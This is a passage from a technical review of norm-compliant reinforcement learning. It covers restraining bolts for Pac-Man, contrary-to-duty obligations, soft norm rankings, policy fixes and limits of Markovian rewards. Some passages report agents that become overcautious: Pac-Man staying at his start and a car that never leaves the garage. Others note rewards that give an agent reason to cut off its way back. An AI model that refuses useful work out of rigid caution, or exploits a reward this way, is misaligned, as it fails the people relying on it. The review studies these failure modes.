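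For these cases, the researchers added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so standing still. They tried it on one recorded position, with one ghost to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. The supervisor allowed Pac-Man only to stand still, because moving east or west would break both norms.

The supervisor can also store past violations. In another test, Pac-Man was free to eat any ghost after eating one, so the researchers added a fact, "violated", that stayed on record for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, he broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 under the plain ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the points from the extra ghosts affected his learning and led him into more situations where he could not avoid eating the first.

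A supervisor that corrects only the next action can also disrupt the agent's plans. When the norms prohibited Pac-Man from eating power pellets, he won only 13.9 per cent of his games, partly because his policy kept selecting moves that the supervisor blocked. This sometimes left him standing still until a ghost caught him.

### The supervisor as a teacher

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moves the theorem prover into training, so that the agent can plan around the norms. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each forbidden action and learns separate estimates of future points and future penalties. One version of the method finds the actions with the lowest expected penalties and, among those, picks the one with the most expected points. The size of the penalty doesn't affect this version's choices, because changing it scales every expected penalty by the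 same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

The method cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Under the norms O(a|⊤) and O(b|¬a), an agent that can do only b or c breaks the first norm either way and incurs the penalty of 1. Doing c also breaks the second norm, but the penalty stays the same, so the agent chooses whichever action earns more points. Neufeld (2024) confirmed this in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* with the pacifist merchant, who avoided the second dangerous area but fought the bandits in the first instead of handing over his goods.

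A Markovian reward could avoid this failure by assigning a penalty of 1 for breaking one norm and 2 for breaking both. The method fails because it treats compliance as all or nothing, as a single LTL formula does.

### Counting violations

Neufeld kept the yes-or-no penalty but added a count of the norms that each action would break in the current state. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected discounted number of non-compliant steps.
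2. Among those, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among those, it takes the action with the most expected points.

In the first dangerous area, fighting and handing over the goods tie at stage 1, but fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant hands them over. On another map, he can avoid the second dangerous area only by going through two other dangerous areas. He chooses to enter the second area, which keeps the total number of violations down, and hands over his goods whenever bandits attack.

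Neufeld also replaced the constant calls to the theorem prover with a table, built before training, that gives the number of violations for each action under each combination of labels. The table took about half a second to build and cut the time for 3,000 episodes of training from 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds.

The count breaks ties but is not part of the reward, so the agent ignores it when planning. If the agent can take either one step that breaks three norms or two steps that break one norm each, it will usually take the single step, because stage 1 counts steps. Stage 2 also affects the choice only when actions tie exactly at stage 1. Exact ties are common in a small game with a table of estimates, but they would be rare if a neural network produced the estimates.

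In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent instead learns the expected number of violations and gives that number priority over its other rewards. With a reward of −1 for each broken norm, the merchant would get −2 for fighting and −1 for handing over his goods. That reward is Markovian and expresses the duty without a tie-break, although it treats all norms as equally serious.

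Neufeld's method has no way to represent deadlines, because the logic it uses does not deal with time.

### Restraining bolts for a neural network

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined restraining bolts with neural networks. Their maze measures 5 by 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. They used four norms:

- Vegan: Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
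- Blue permission: he may eat the blue ghost.
- Hungry: he must eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- Forfeit: after eating a ghost, he must give up a turn by standing still. (The researchers call this norm "penalty".)

| Set of norms | Vegan | Blue permission | Hungry | Forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | yes | | | |
| Vegetarian | yes | yes | | |
| Hungry | | | yes | |
| Hungry vegan | yes | | yes | |
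| Hungry vegetarian | yes | yes | yes | |
| Hungry vegan with forfeit | yes | | yes | yes |

As in the library example, the agent learns in the extended MDP. The network receives 83 numbers that describe the game, such as the ghosts' positions and the score. It also has one input for each state of each norm's automaton, set to 1 when the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Ten automata with four states each add 40 inputs. In a table of estimates, each automaton would multiply the number of rows.

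The researchers compared two standard algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) train a network to estimate the value of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network to output the probability of each action and limits how far one update can change those probabilities. DQN needed 2.5 million steps to learn the vegan norm and 5 to 10 million for the vegetarian set. PPO did better on the hungry norm and on the two sets that combine that norm with a full ban on eating ghosts. It used 10 million steps for the hungry norm alone and 20 million for the combined sets. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core.

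### Learning to give up a turn

For the final results, the researchers trained 20 policies for each combination of algorithm and norms and tested each policy on 10,000 games. The table gives averages per game.

| Agent | Hungry violations | Ghosts eaten | Forfeit violations | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| PPO, hungry vegan | 0.036 | 1.03 | not measured | 82% |
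| PPO, hungry vegan with forfeit | 0.033 | 1.10 | 0.0032 | 90% |
| DQN, no norms | 0.65 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% |
| DQN, hungry vegan | 0.41 | 0.09 | not measured | 18% |
| DQN, hungry vegan with forfeit | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 77% |

With the forfeit rule in force, the PPO agent failed to give up a turn for about 3 in every 1,000 ghosts it ate, compared with 930 in 1,000 for the agent without norms. It violated the vegan norm 1.10 times per game, which is close to the minimum for an agent that obeys the hungry norm, because that norm takes priority and requires eating one ghost.

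Adding the forfeit did not make the other norms harder for PPO to learn, and its win rate rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The forfeit may not have caused this rise or DQN's much larger improvement, because the researchers searched for new penalties for each set of norms. Without the forfeit, DQN had learned an odd strategy. In at least half of its games, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline for eating one, so he cannot have reached 100 points in those games.

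Two features of the test make the forfeit easy to learn. First, Pac-Man loses only one point by giving up a turn, though standing still may also put him in danger, and the researchers considered only penalties of 50 or more. The merchant, by contrast, had to give up everything he was carrying. Second, the hungry norm makes Pac-Man eat a ghost in almost every game, so he gets plenty of practice at the forfeit. Under the vegan norm alone, PPO ate only about one ghost in 200 games. An agent that violates the norm so rarely would have the same difficulty as Smith, who rarely attacks and so rarely learns how to behave afterwards. The researchers did not test the forfeit with the vegan norm alone.

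The forfeit needs little or no memory. The general formula for a punctual duty gives the violation specification F(*eat* ∧ ¬*stop*), which becomes true if Pac-Man eats a ghost without standing still at the same step. A penalty for this violation is Markovian if the labels cover actions. If "after" means the next turn, the formula becomes F(*eat* ∧ X ¬*stop*), and the automaton has to store for one step that he has just eaten a ghost, unless the game state already shows it. Most of the memory in this set of norms is for the hungry norm, whose automaton tracks whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost before the deadline. The experiment therefore does not test a duty like the data company's, which depends on a violation further in the past.

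### Images and labels

In a second series of experiments, the network received the two most recent frames in greyscale instead of the 83 numbers. With DQN, the agent learned the vegan norm very well, eating fewer than one ghost in 1,000 games. It also learned the vegetarian and hungry sets, though with more violations. But training failed for all three sets that combine the hungry and vegan norms, including the one with the forfeit.

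Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay in one of the penalties. Pac-Man receives the penalty for eating a ghost immediately, but he receives the penalty for not eating one only when his score reaches 100, so the network has difficulty learning to connect it with the chances he missed earlier. The violation specifications were the same as in the successful experiments, so the problem seems to lie in the learning rather than in what the reward can express. The researchers suggest adapting potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning.

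Even the agents that learned from images did not have to recognise violations, because the researchers gave the automata labels marking when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Outside a game, a camera or another program would have to produce these labels, and the researchers warn that wrong ones would lead to undeserved or missing penalties.

Detection errors are a particular problem for a contrary-to-duty obligation, because a false report of a violation also triggers the second duty. Suppose a detector wrongly reports an eaten ghost at 2 per cent of steps. Pac-Man needs at least 55 steps to eat 55 pellets, so each game he wins would contain at least 1.1 false reports on average, as many as the ghosts he really eats. About half of the turns he forfeits would then be due to false reports. The experiments show that a network can learn what to do after reliably reported violations, but they do not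 show how well it would learn from unreliable reports.

### The car that never leaves the garage

The merchant's calculated penalties enforced a strict lexicographic ordering of the norms. Neufeld and colleagues argue that such an ordering goes wrong when the environment involves risk. If a self-driving car's top priority is to avoid collisions, it should never leave the garage, because a parked car can't collide with anything, while any trip carries some risk that no benefit can outweigh.

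Pac-Man had already done something similar when *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gave the norms strict priority in a larger maze. He stayed at his starting position, where he could not violate them. Schiehl (2023) also found, in a thesis, that lexicographic agents learned to comply in a simplified game but did less well in a more complex one.

The 2026 experiments therefore use a softer ranking. Each norm $i$ has a rank $w(i)$, with higher numbers for more important norms, and a compliance score $f_i$, which is 1 if the agent never violates the norm and 0 if it violates the norm as often as possible. The researchers rate a policy by

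$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average game score}}{\text{highest possible score}} + \sum_i b^{w(i)} f_i.$$

The parameter $b$ controls how much each rank outweighs the one below. At $b = 1$, the game score and all the norms count equally. As $b$ grows, the rating approaches a strict ordering. The researchers chose $b = 10$, so in the hungry vegetarian set the hungry norm has a weight of 100 and the ban on eating orange ghosts a weight of 10. Raising $b$ further made Pac-Man only slightly better at obeying the hungry norm but much worse at leaving the orange ghost alone.

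For the car, suppose that a trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0, and avoiding collisions is the only norm, with rank 1. The parked car gets a rating of $b$. If the probability of a collision is $p$, driving gets $1 + b(1-p)$, which is higher whenever $p$ is below $1/b$. With $b = 10$, the car would leave the garage even with a 9 per cent chance of a collision. For it to accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance, $b$ must be at least a million. The softer ranking lets the car drive by weighing the risk of a collision against the value of the trip, and the designer has to choose how much weight collisions get, as with the penalty for Smith's murders.

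The agent learns from the game's points and the norms' penalties. It never sees $\zeta$, which the researchers use to choose the penalties. For each set of norms, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. The researchers trained five policies for each combination, ran each policy for 1,000 games and calculated the average rating. A set of norms that needs 20 million steps takes five hours per policy, or about 2,500 hours of processor time in total.

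The search can miss better penalties, and it lacks the guarantee that came with the merchant's calculated weights. But when the researchers tried it on the merchant's map, it found different penalties that led to the same behaviour.

### Planning around violations

A new norm may come into force while an agent is already at work, and retraining takes time. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a "policy fix" for such cases. Once someone notices that the agent is violating a norm, a planner chooses its actions instead. The planner uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that Gupta and colleagues also applied to the case of Jones and his neighbours.

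At each step, the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and considers every way the environment might respond. It picks the plan with the smallest worst-case penalty for violations. If several plans are equally good, it follows the agent's learned preferences as closely as it can. In one example, an agent crosses a garden and must not step on frogs, which move unpredictably. A strict plan keeps the frogs safe, but the agent may never finish crossing. Adam and Eiter therefore also allow a version that weighs violations against reward.

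OFTEN-DEEPRL, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published in 2025, builds policy fixes into deep reinforcement learning. Neufeld and colleagues compared their own results with the published figures for both methods:

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: games won | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 0.024 | 88% |
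| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 0.053 | 90% |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 0.03 | 88% |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88% | 0.05 | 74% |

The bolts have a clear advantage on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian set, the bolt with DQN had about as many violations as policy fixes and more than OFTEN-DEEPRL, though it won more games than either. The bolts used more training steps, but each step was faster because it involved no planning. Both planning methods need a model of how the environment works, whereas a bolt needs only labels and formulas. However, a policy fix can enforce a new norm without retraining the agent.

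The comparison leaves out the forfeit because both planning methods handle only maintenance norms, which apply at every step. A policy fix starts after a violation, but it enforces the norm the agent has just broken and adds no new duty. Answer set programming itself can express more than maintenance norms. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) represents puzzles about obligation using constraints that a solution may break for a penalty, and applies the approach to Pac-Man's vegan and vegetarian norms. A planner that used such constraints could penalize Pac-Man once for eating a ghost and again for not giving up his turn, much as a restraining bolt does.

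## The medicine cabinet: duties derived from rewards, and duties about chances

The merchant's designers started with norms and then looked for penalties that would enforce them. One can also start with a reward and work out which duties it creates. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the example of a medicine cabinet that ought to be full. If it isn't, the agent ought to place an order next. Suppose a care robot has only a reward, and its designer wants to know whether that reward creates these two duties.

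### What the best action guarantees

In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas answer such questions with a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. It is a "stit" logic, where "stit" is short for "sees to it that". Possible histories branch from each moment, and choosing an action rules out some of them. An agent sees to it that p if p is true in every history its action leaves open.

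The agent *ought* to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p. An earlier version of the logic, in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), had no probabilities. The newer version compares actions by their expected value, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. When the value of a history is its discounted total reward, this comparison also defines an optimal policy in an MDP.

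In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's small example, an agent first chooses between two actions, here called going left and going right. Going right earns 10 or 5 with equal probability, for an average of 7.5, and B is true either way. Going left leads to a second choice, where the agent can make A true and earn 7, or make B true and earn 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise, for an average of 6.8. Going left is therefore worth 7, so at the start the agent ought to go right and see to it that B. If it goes left anyway, its best remaining action earns 7, and it now ought to see to it that A.

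The logic derives duties afresh at each moment, so it needs no special operator for what an agent ought to do after a wrong choice. Hansson also bases duties on the best that remains, but he ranks worlds, whereas this logic ranks gambles.

The statement p can itself be about probability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write it in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic that can express conditions such as "with probability at least 0.7, the agent eventually reaches the checkpoint". To find out whether an agent has a given duty in a given state, their program does the following:

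1. It calculates which actions are optimal in that state.
2. For each optimal action, it builds a copy of the model in which that action is the only one available at the start.
3. It checks p in every copy. If p is true in all of them, the agent has the duty.

This version fixes only the first action, so p must hold whatever the agent does afterwards. The later paper extends the logic to whole policies, so p must hold only if the agent keeps acting optimally.

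As in Loewer and Belzer's theory, anything unavoidable counts as obligatory. Most of the duties the program generated at random for a small grid were trivial in this way. One concerned a wall square, which the agent can't enter. Even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 duties, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained a second program to predict which a designer would find interesting. Four graduate students gave its suggestions an average score of 66 out of 100, compared with 13 for random duties.

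### Starting with a short cabinet

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests a contrary-to-duty obligation by forcing the agent into the violation and checking what it ought to do from there. A made-up reward for the cabinet shows why this is necessary.

| Cabinet | Action | Reward | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | restock | 3 | full |
| full | skip restocking | 4 | short |
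| short | place an order | −1 | full |
| short | wait | 1 | short |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, restocking every day is worth 30. From a short cabinet, ordering is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 30 = 26$, and waiting forever is worth 10. From a full cabinet, skipping one day and then ordering is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 26 = 27.4$, which is less than 30. So the robot ought to keep the cabinet full, and if the cabinet is short, it ought to order more.

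Now suppose orders become expensive, and the reward for placing one falls to −20. When the cabinet is full, restocking is still worth 30 and skipping is worth only $4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 13$, so the primary obligation still holds. But when the cabinet is short, ordering is worth $-20 + 27 = 7$ and waiting is still worth 10, so the robot now ought to wait.

A designer who starts every check with a full cabinet will not notice the change, because the robot keeps the cabinet full under both rewards. She has to start with a cabinet that is short of medicine, just as a tester had to put Smith in the state after an attack. Here she can run the check by calculation, without letting any real patient run out of medicine, but she needs a model of the environment.

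### Bad rewards and bad duties

So when orders are expensive, the logic implies that the robot has a duty to leave patients without medicine. It also implies that Smith ought to kill Jones gently if someone pays him enough. Most people would say he ought not to kill Jones, whatever anyone pays him.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas don't claim otherwise. They say their logic is "utilitarian" only in name and doesn't commit to any ethical theory. For them, an agent's obligations describe what it is trying to achieve when it acts optimally. Rewards contain ethical and social values that are hard to see in a table of numbers, and the logic makes them visible. The designer of a nurse robot, for example, might expect it to have a duty to help patients but be surprised that it also has a duty to sometimes speed away afterwards.

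On this reading, finding a bad duty is useful, because the designer then knows to change the reward. But she has to decide for herself which duties are bad, since the logic's only standard is the reward.

The answer also depends on whose probabilities go into the expected value. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) takes these probabilities from the agent's beliefs. A robot whose broken sensor shows a full cabinet might then have no duty to order medicine, even though its patients need it.

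Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raise a deeper problem with deriving duties from utility maximisation. Every duty would need a utility that produces it, and for some duties there may be no Markovian reward that does. One could assign utilities to whole histories instead, but then someone has to say which histories are better, and the natural way to do so is to write down the duty as a formula. This would be circular, because the duty was supposed to come from the utility. Makarova and Abbas don't resolve this. In practice, they keep the norm as a formula and use the reward only for the agent's mission.

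### Changing the policy instead of the reward

If an agent's policy doesn't meet a duty, a designer can also leave the reward alone and repair the policy. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes a method that modifies an existing policy until it meets the obligation. Makarova and Abbas look for the policy that earns the most among those that comply. For a duty to reach a goal with probability at least $\lambda$, their algorithm works like this:

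1. Find any policy that meets the duty from the start state.
2. Go to a state and calculate, for each action, the chance of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action now and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this chance is below $\lambda$.
4. Of the remaining actions, take the one with the highest value for the mission, and switch to it if it improves the policy.
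5. Repeat for all the states until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the final policy meets the duty and that no single permitted change would improve it. The proof seems to have a gap, because step 3 treats each state separately. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.4$ and that the agent reaches a bridge from the start half the time and otherwise gets stuck. From the bridge, it always reaches the goal, so its chance of reaching the goal from the start is 0.5. At the bridge, the algorithm may now switch to a more rewarding action that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, since 0.4 is still high enough there. But the chance from the start then falls to 0.2, which is below $\lambda$. Checking the start state again after every change would prevent this. In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas did check that the final policies met the duty.

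The experiments used two small environments. In one with four states, the agent had to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4. The algorithm changed two actions, which raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, the highest possible. In a grid with six states, the algorithm got stuck at a value of 26.03, although the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71. Occasionally switching to a random permitted action can help it escape. Another duty on the same grid was to reach a goal with probability at least 0.85 without first crossing a hazard. With the best setting, the algorithm found the best policy for this duty in 42 of 100 runs.

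The algorithm's main weakness for contrary-to-duty obligations is that once the agent can no longer reach the goal, it permits every action, because none of them can help. The agent then does whatever earns the most reward. A single formula for the two driving norms has the same problem. The designer would need to add a further constraint on what the agent does once the goal is out of reach.

### A chance of at least 0.7

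Could a reward express the duty about the checkpoint instead? Suppose that the agent has three routes:

| Route | Chance of arriving | Points |
|---|---|---|
| road | 0.95 | 2 |
| shortcut | 0.75 | 6 |
| frozen lake | 0.5 | 10 |

The shortcut earns more than the other route that meets the duty. If arriving earns an extra 18, the expected totals are 19.1 for the road, 19.5 for the shortcut and 19 for the lake, so the agent takes the shortcut. Any bonus between 16 and 20 leads to the same choice.

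But an agent that can choose at random does better still. If it takes the shortcut 80 per cent of the time and the lake 20 per cent, it arrives with probability exactly 0.7 and earns 6.8 points on average. No bonus makes this mixture better than both of its routes, because its total always lies between theirs. A bonus of 16 makes the shortcut, the lake and every mixture of the two worth 18, so the best compliant policy scores the same as one that always crosses the lake.

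Memory doesn't help either. Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward over whole histories can rank policies by whether they reach such a threshold. If histories in which the agent arrives score $a$ and all others score $b$, a policy that arrives with probability $p$ has an expected score of

$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

This is a straight line when plotted against $p$. The duty requires a step function, with all policies with $p$ below 0.7 equally bad and all others equally good. A reward machine can't express this duty either, because it only assigns rewards to histories.

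One remedy is to calculate the expected score first and then apply the threshold to it. But ordinary algorithms, which add up rewards step by step, no longer apply. A sharp threshold also gives a learner little guidance, since raising its chance from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't change its rating if both values are below the threshold.

### Several goals and one number

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of task that are difficult to express with a Markovian reward. They note that any deterministic policy is optimal under some such reward, so they ask whether a reward can rank all policies correctly, including those that choose at random.

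Their first theorem is about agents with several rewards, one for each goal, and a rule that ranks policies by their values for these goals. If a single Markovian reward can produce the same ranking, then so can a weighted sum of the separate rewards. A single Markovian reward can therefore express only rules that amount to a weighted sum.

Suppose a robot cares for two patients and we judge it by how well it treats the one who is worse off. If it spends all its time on one patient, that patient gets 10 and the other gets 0. If it divides its time at random, each gets 5 on average, which is better because the worse-off patient gets 5 instead of 0. If we instead score each policy by a weighted sum of what the patients get, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the three policies are worth $10w_1$, $10w_2$ and $5w_1 + 5w_2$. The last is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

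The theorem also rules out lexicographic orderings and maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another, except in degenerate cases. The merchant's calculated weights, which respected a lexicographic ordering of the norms, are consistent with this because they only had to make the right policy optimal, without ranking all policies lexicographically. With a penalty of 31 per violation, for example, giving up 10 points to avoid 0.1 violations on average lowers the total by 6.9, although the lexicographic ordering counts it as an improvement.

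Learning algorithms exist for lexicographic orderings and for constraints. Skalse and Abate also sketch a more general method that works for any smooth function of the separate values. It improves the policy by following the function's slope, but it needs an estimate for each goal, and sharp rules such as "help the worse-off patient" need a smooth approximation. The number of goals can also become a problem. Subramani and colleagues show that several rewards can reproduce any numerical rating of policies based on the histories they produce, but their construction uses one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 1,600 rewards for 20 states and four actions.

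### Caution after a loss

The second theorem is about risk. Suppose the robot can choose either 5 doses of a medicine for certain or a 50% chance of 11 doses and otherwise none. The gamble averages 5.5 doses, but many people would choose the certain 5. Economists model such caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total before averaging.

Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the returns of one are the returns of the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Both rewards therefore rank all gambles over histories in the same order, so a designer who wants to keep the ranking of histories but make the agent more cautious can't do so by switching to another Markovian reward.

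This is because the right choice can depend on what the agent already has. If the cabinet is empty, the square root of the total is 2.24 for the certain doses and averages 1.66 for the gamble, so the robot should take the certain doses. If the cabinet already holds 100 doses, the figures are 10.25 and 10.27, so the robot should gamble. A duty to take no chances after letting the cabinet run low depends on the stock in the same way.

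Memory does help in this case. If the state includes the number of doses, the reward for each delivery can be the increase in the square root of that number, and this reward is Markovian. However, this requires a separate state for every possible stock level.

### Being able to go back

The third kind of task depends on what *could* happen. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start, which requires the agent to keep a return possible but not to actually return. They represent modal tasks with a reward that depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

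We can add a contrary-to-duty obligation that an agent that has cut off the way back must restore it. This duty makes more sense with a time limit. Without one, an agent that can restore the way back can still return by restoring it first, so it hasn't really cut it off, and an agent that can't restore it can't fulfil the duty. Suppose that the care robot must always be able to get back to the medicine cabinet within two minutes, and that if it can't, it must make that possible again.

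The robot enters a ward and the door closes behind it. In one building, the door opens from the inside. In another, it locks, and the robot needs five minutes to fetch a key. The state records where the robot is and whether it has the key, but not what kind of door it is. Compare two histories:

- The robot enters, fetches the key and then looks after its patients.
- The robot enters and looks after its patients straight away.

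The first history is better in the building with the locking door, because the robot restores its way back, but the second is better in the other building, because the robot doesn't waste five minutes. Both histories are possible in both buildings. A reward over histories gives each history the same score in either building, so it ranks them wrongly in one of the buildings.

For the data company, one remembered bit was enough because lawful and unlawful data had different pasts. The robot's past is the same in both buildings, so there is no difference to remember. Trying the door would make the histories differ, but the robot's duty has already begun by then, because it starts as soon as the door locks.

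A designer who knows the building can easily write a Markovian reward for this task by penalising the robot for being without the key in a ward whose door locks. Skalse and Abate's third theorem generalises this. In any one environment, some Markovian reward ranks policies as the modal task does, but no single Markovian reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. Skalse and Abate consider the first half of this result of little use, because the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can't return, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped.

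A duty to be *able* to do something is still easier than the duty about the checkpoint. Whether the robot could get back in time depends only on its state and the building, so a map is enough to determine this. Whether it will reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7 also depends on its policy, including what it would do in states it may never visit.

### Learning what is possible

Skalse and Abate outline a way for an agent to learn modal tasks without a map. The agent also learns the best value it could achieve on a side task, such as getting back to the cabinet, and its reward for the main task depends on that value. It can use Q-learning for the side task, because Q-learning can estimate the value of going back even while the agent is doing something else.

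Suppose the side task gives a reward of 1 for getting back, then ends, and its discount factor is 0.9 per minute. If the robot can get back in two minutes, the side task is worth 0.9. If it first has to spend five minutes fetching a key, the side task is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. A large enough penalty for values below 0.9 makes the robot fetch the key in the building with the locking door, but gives it no reason to fetch the key in the other building. The same rule works in both buildings because the robot learns the value of going back separately in each.

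For the instruction about returning to the start, Skalse and Abate suggest multiplying the ordinary reward by a number that falls to 0 when the agent can't return. This works if the ordinary rewards are positive. But if the ordinary reward is −1 at every step, the agent has a reason to cut off its way back, because each −1 then becomes 0.

They also suggest letting the reward depend on whether certain PCTL formulas are true, which would allow exact conditions such as "can get back within two minutes". The agent would then have to learn from experience whether each formula is true.

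Skalse and Abate have not implemented or tested either method. They expect the first to find an optimal policy in small environments if the agent keeps exploring, but warn that learning could be slow. An agent mostly does whatever seems best for its main task, so a robot that rarely goes back to the cabinet may take a long time to learn whether it can.
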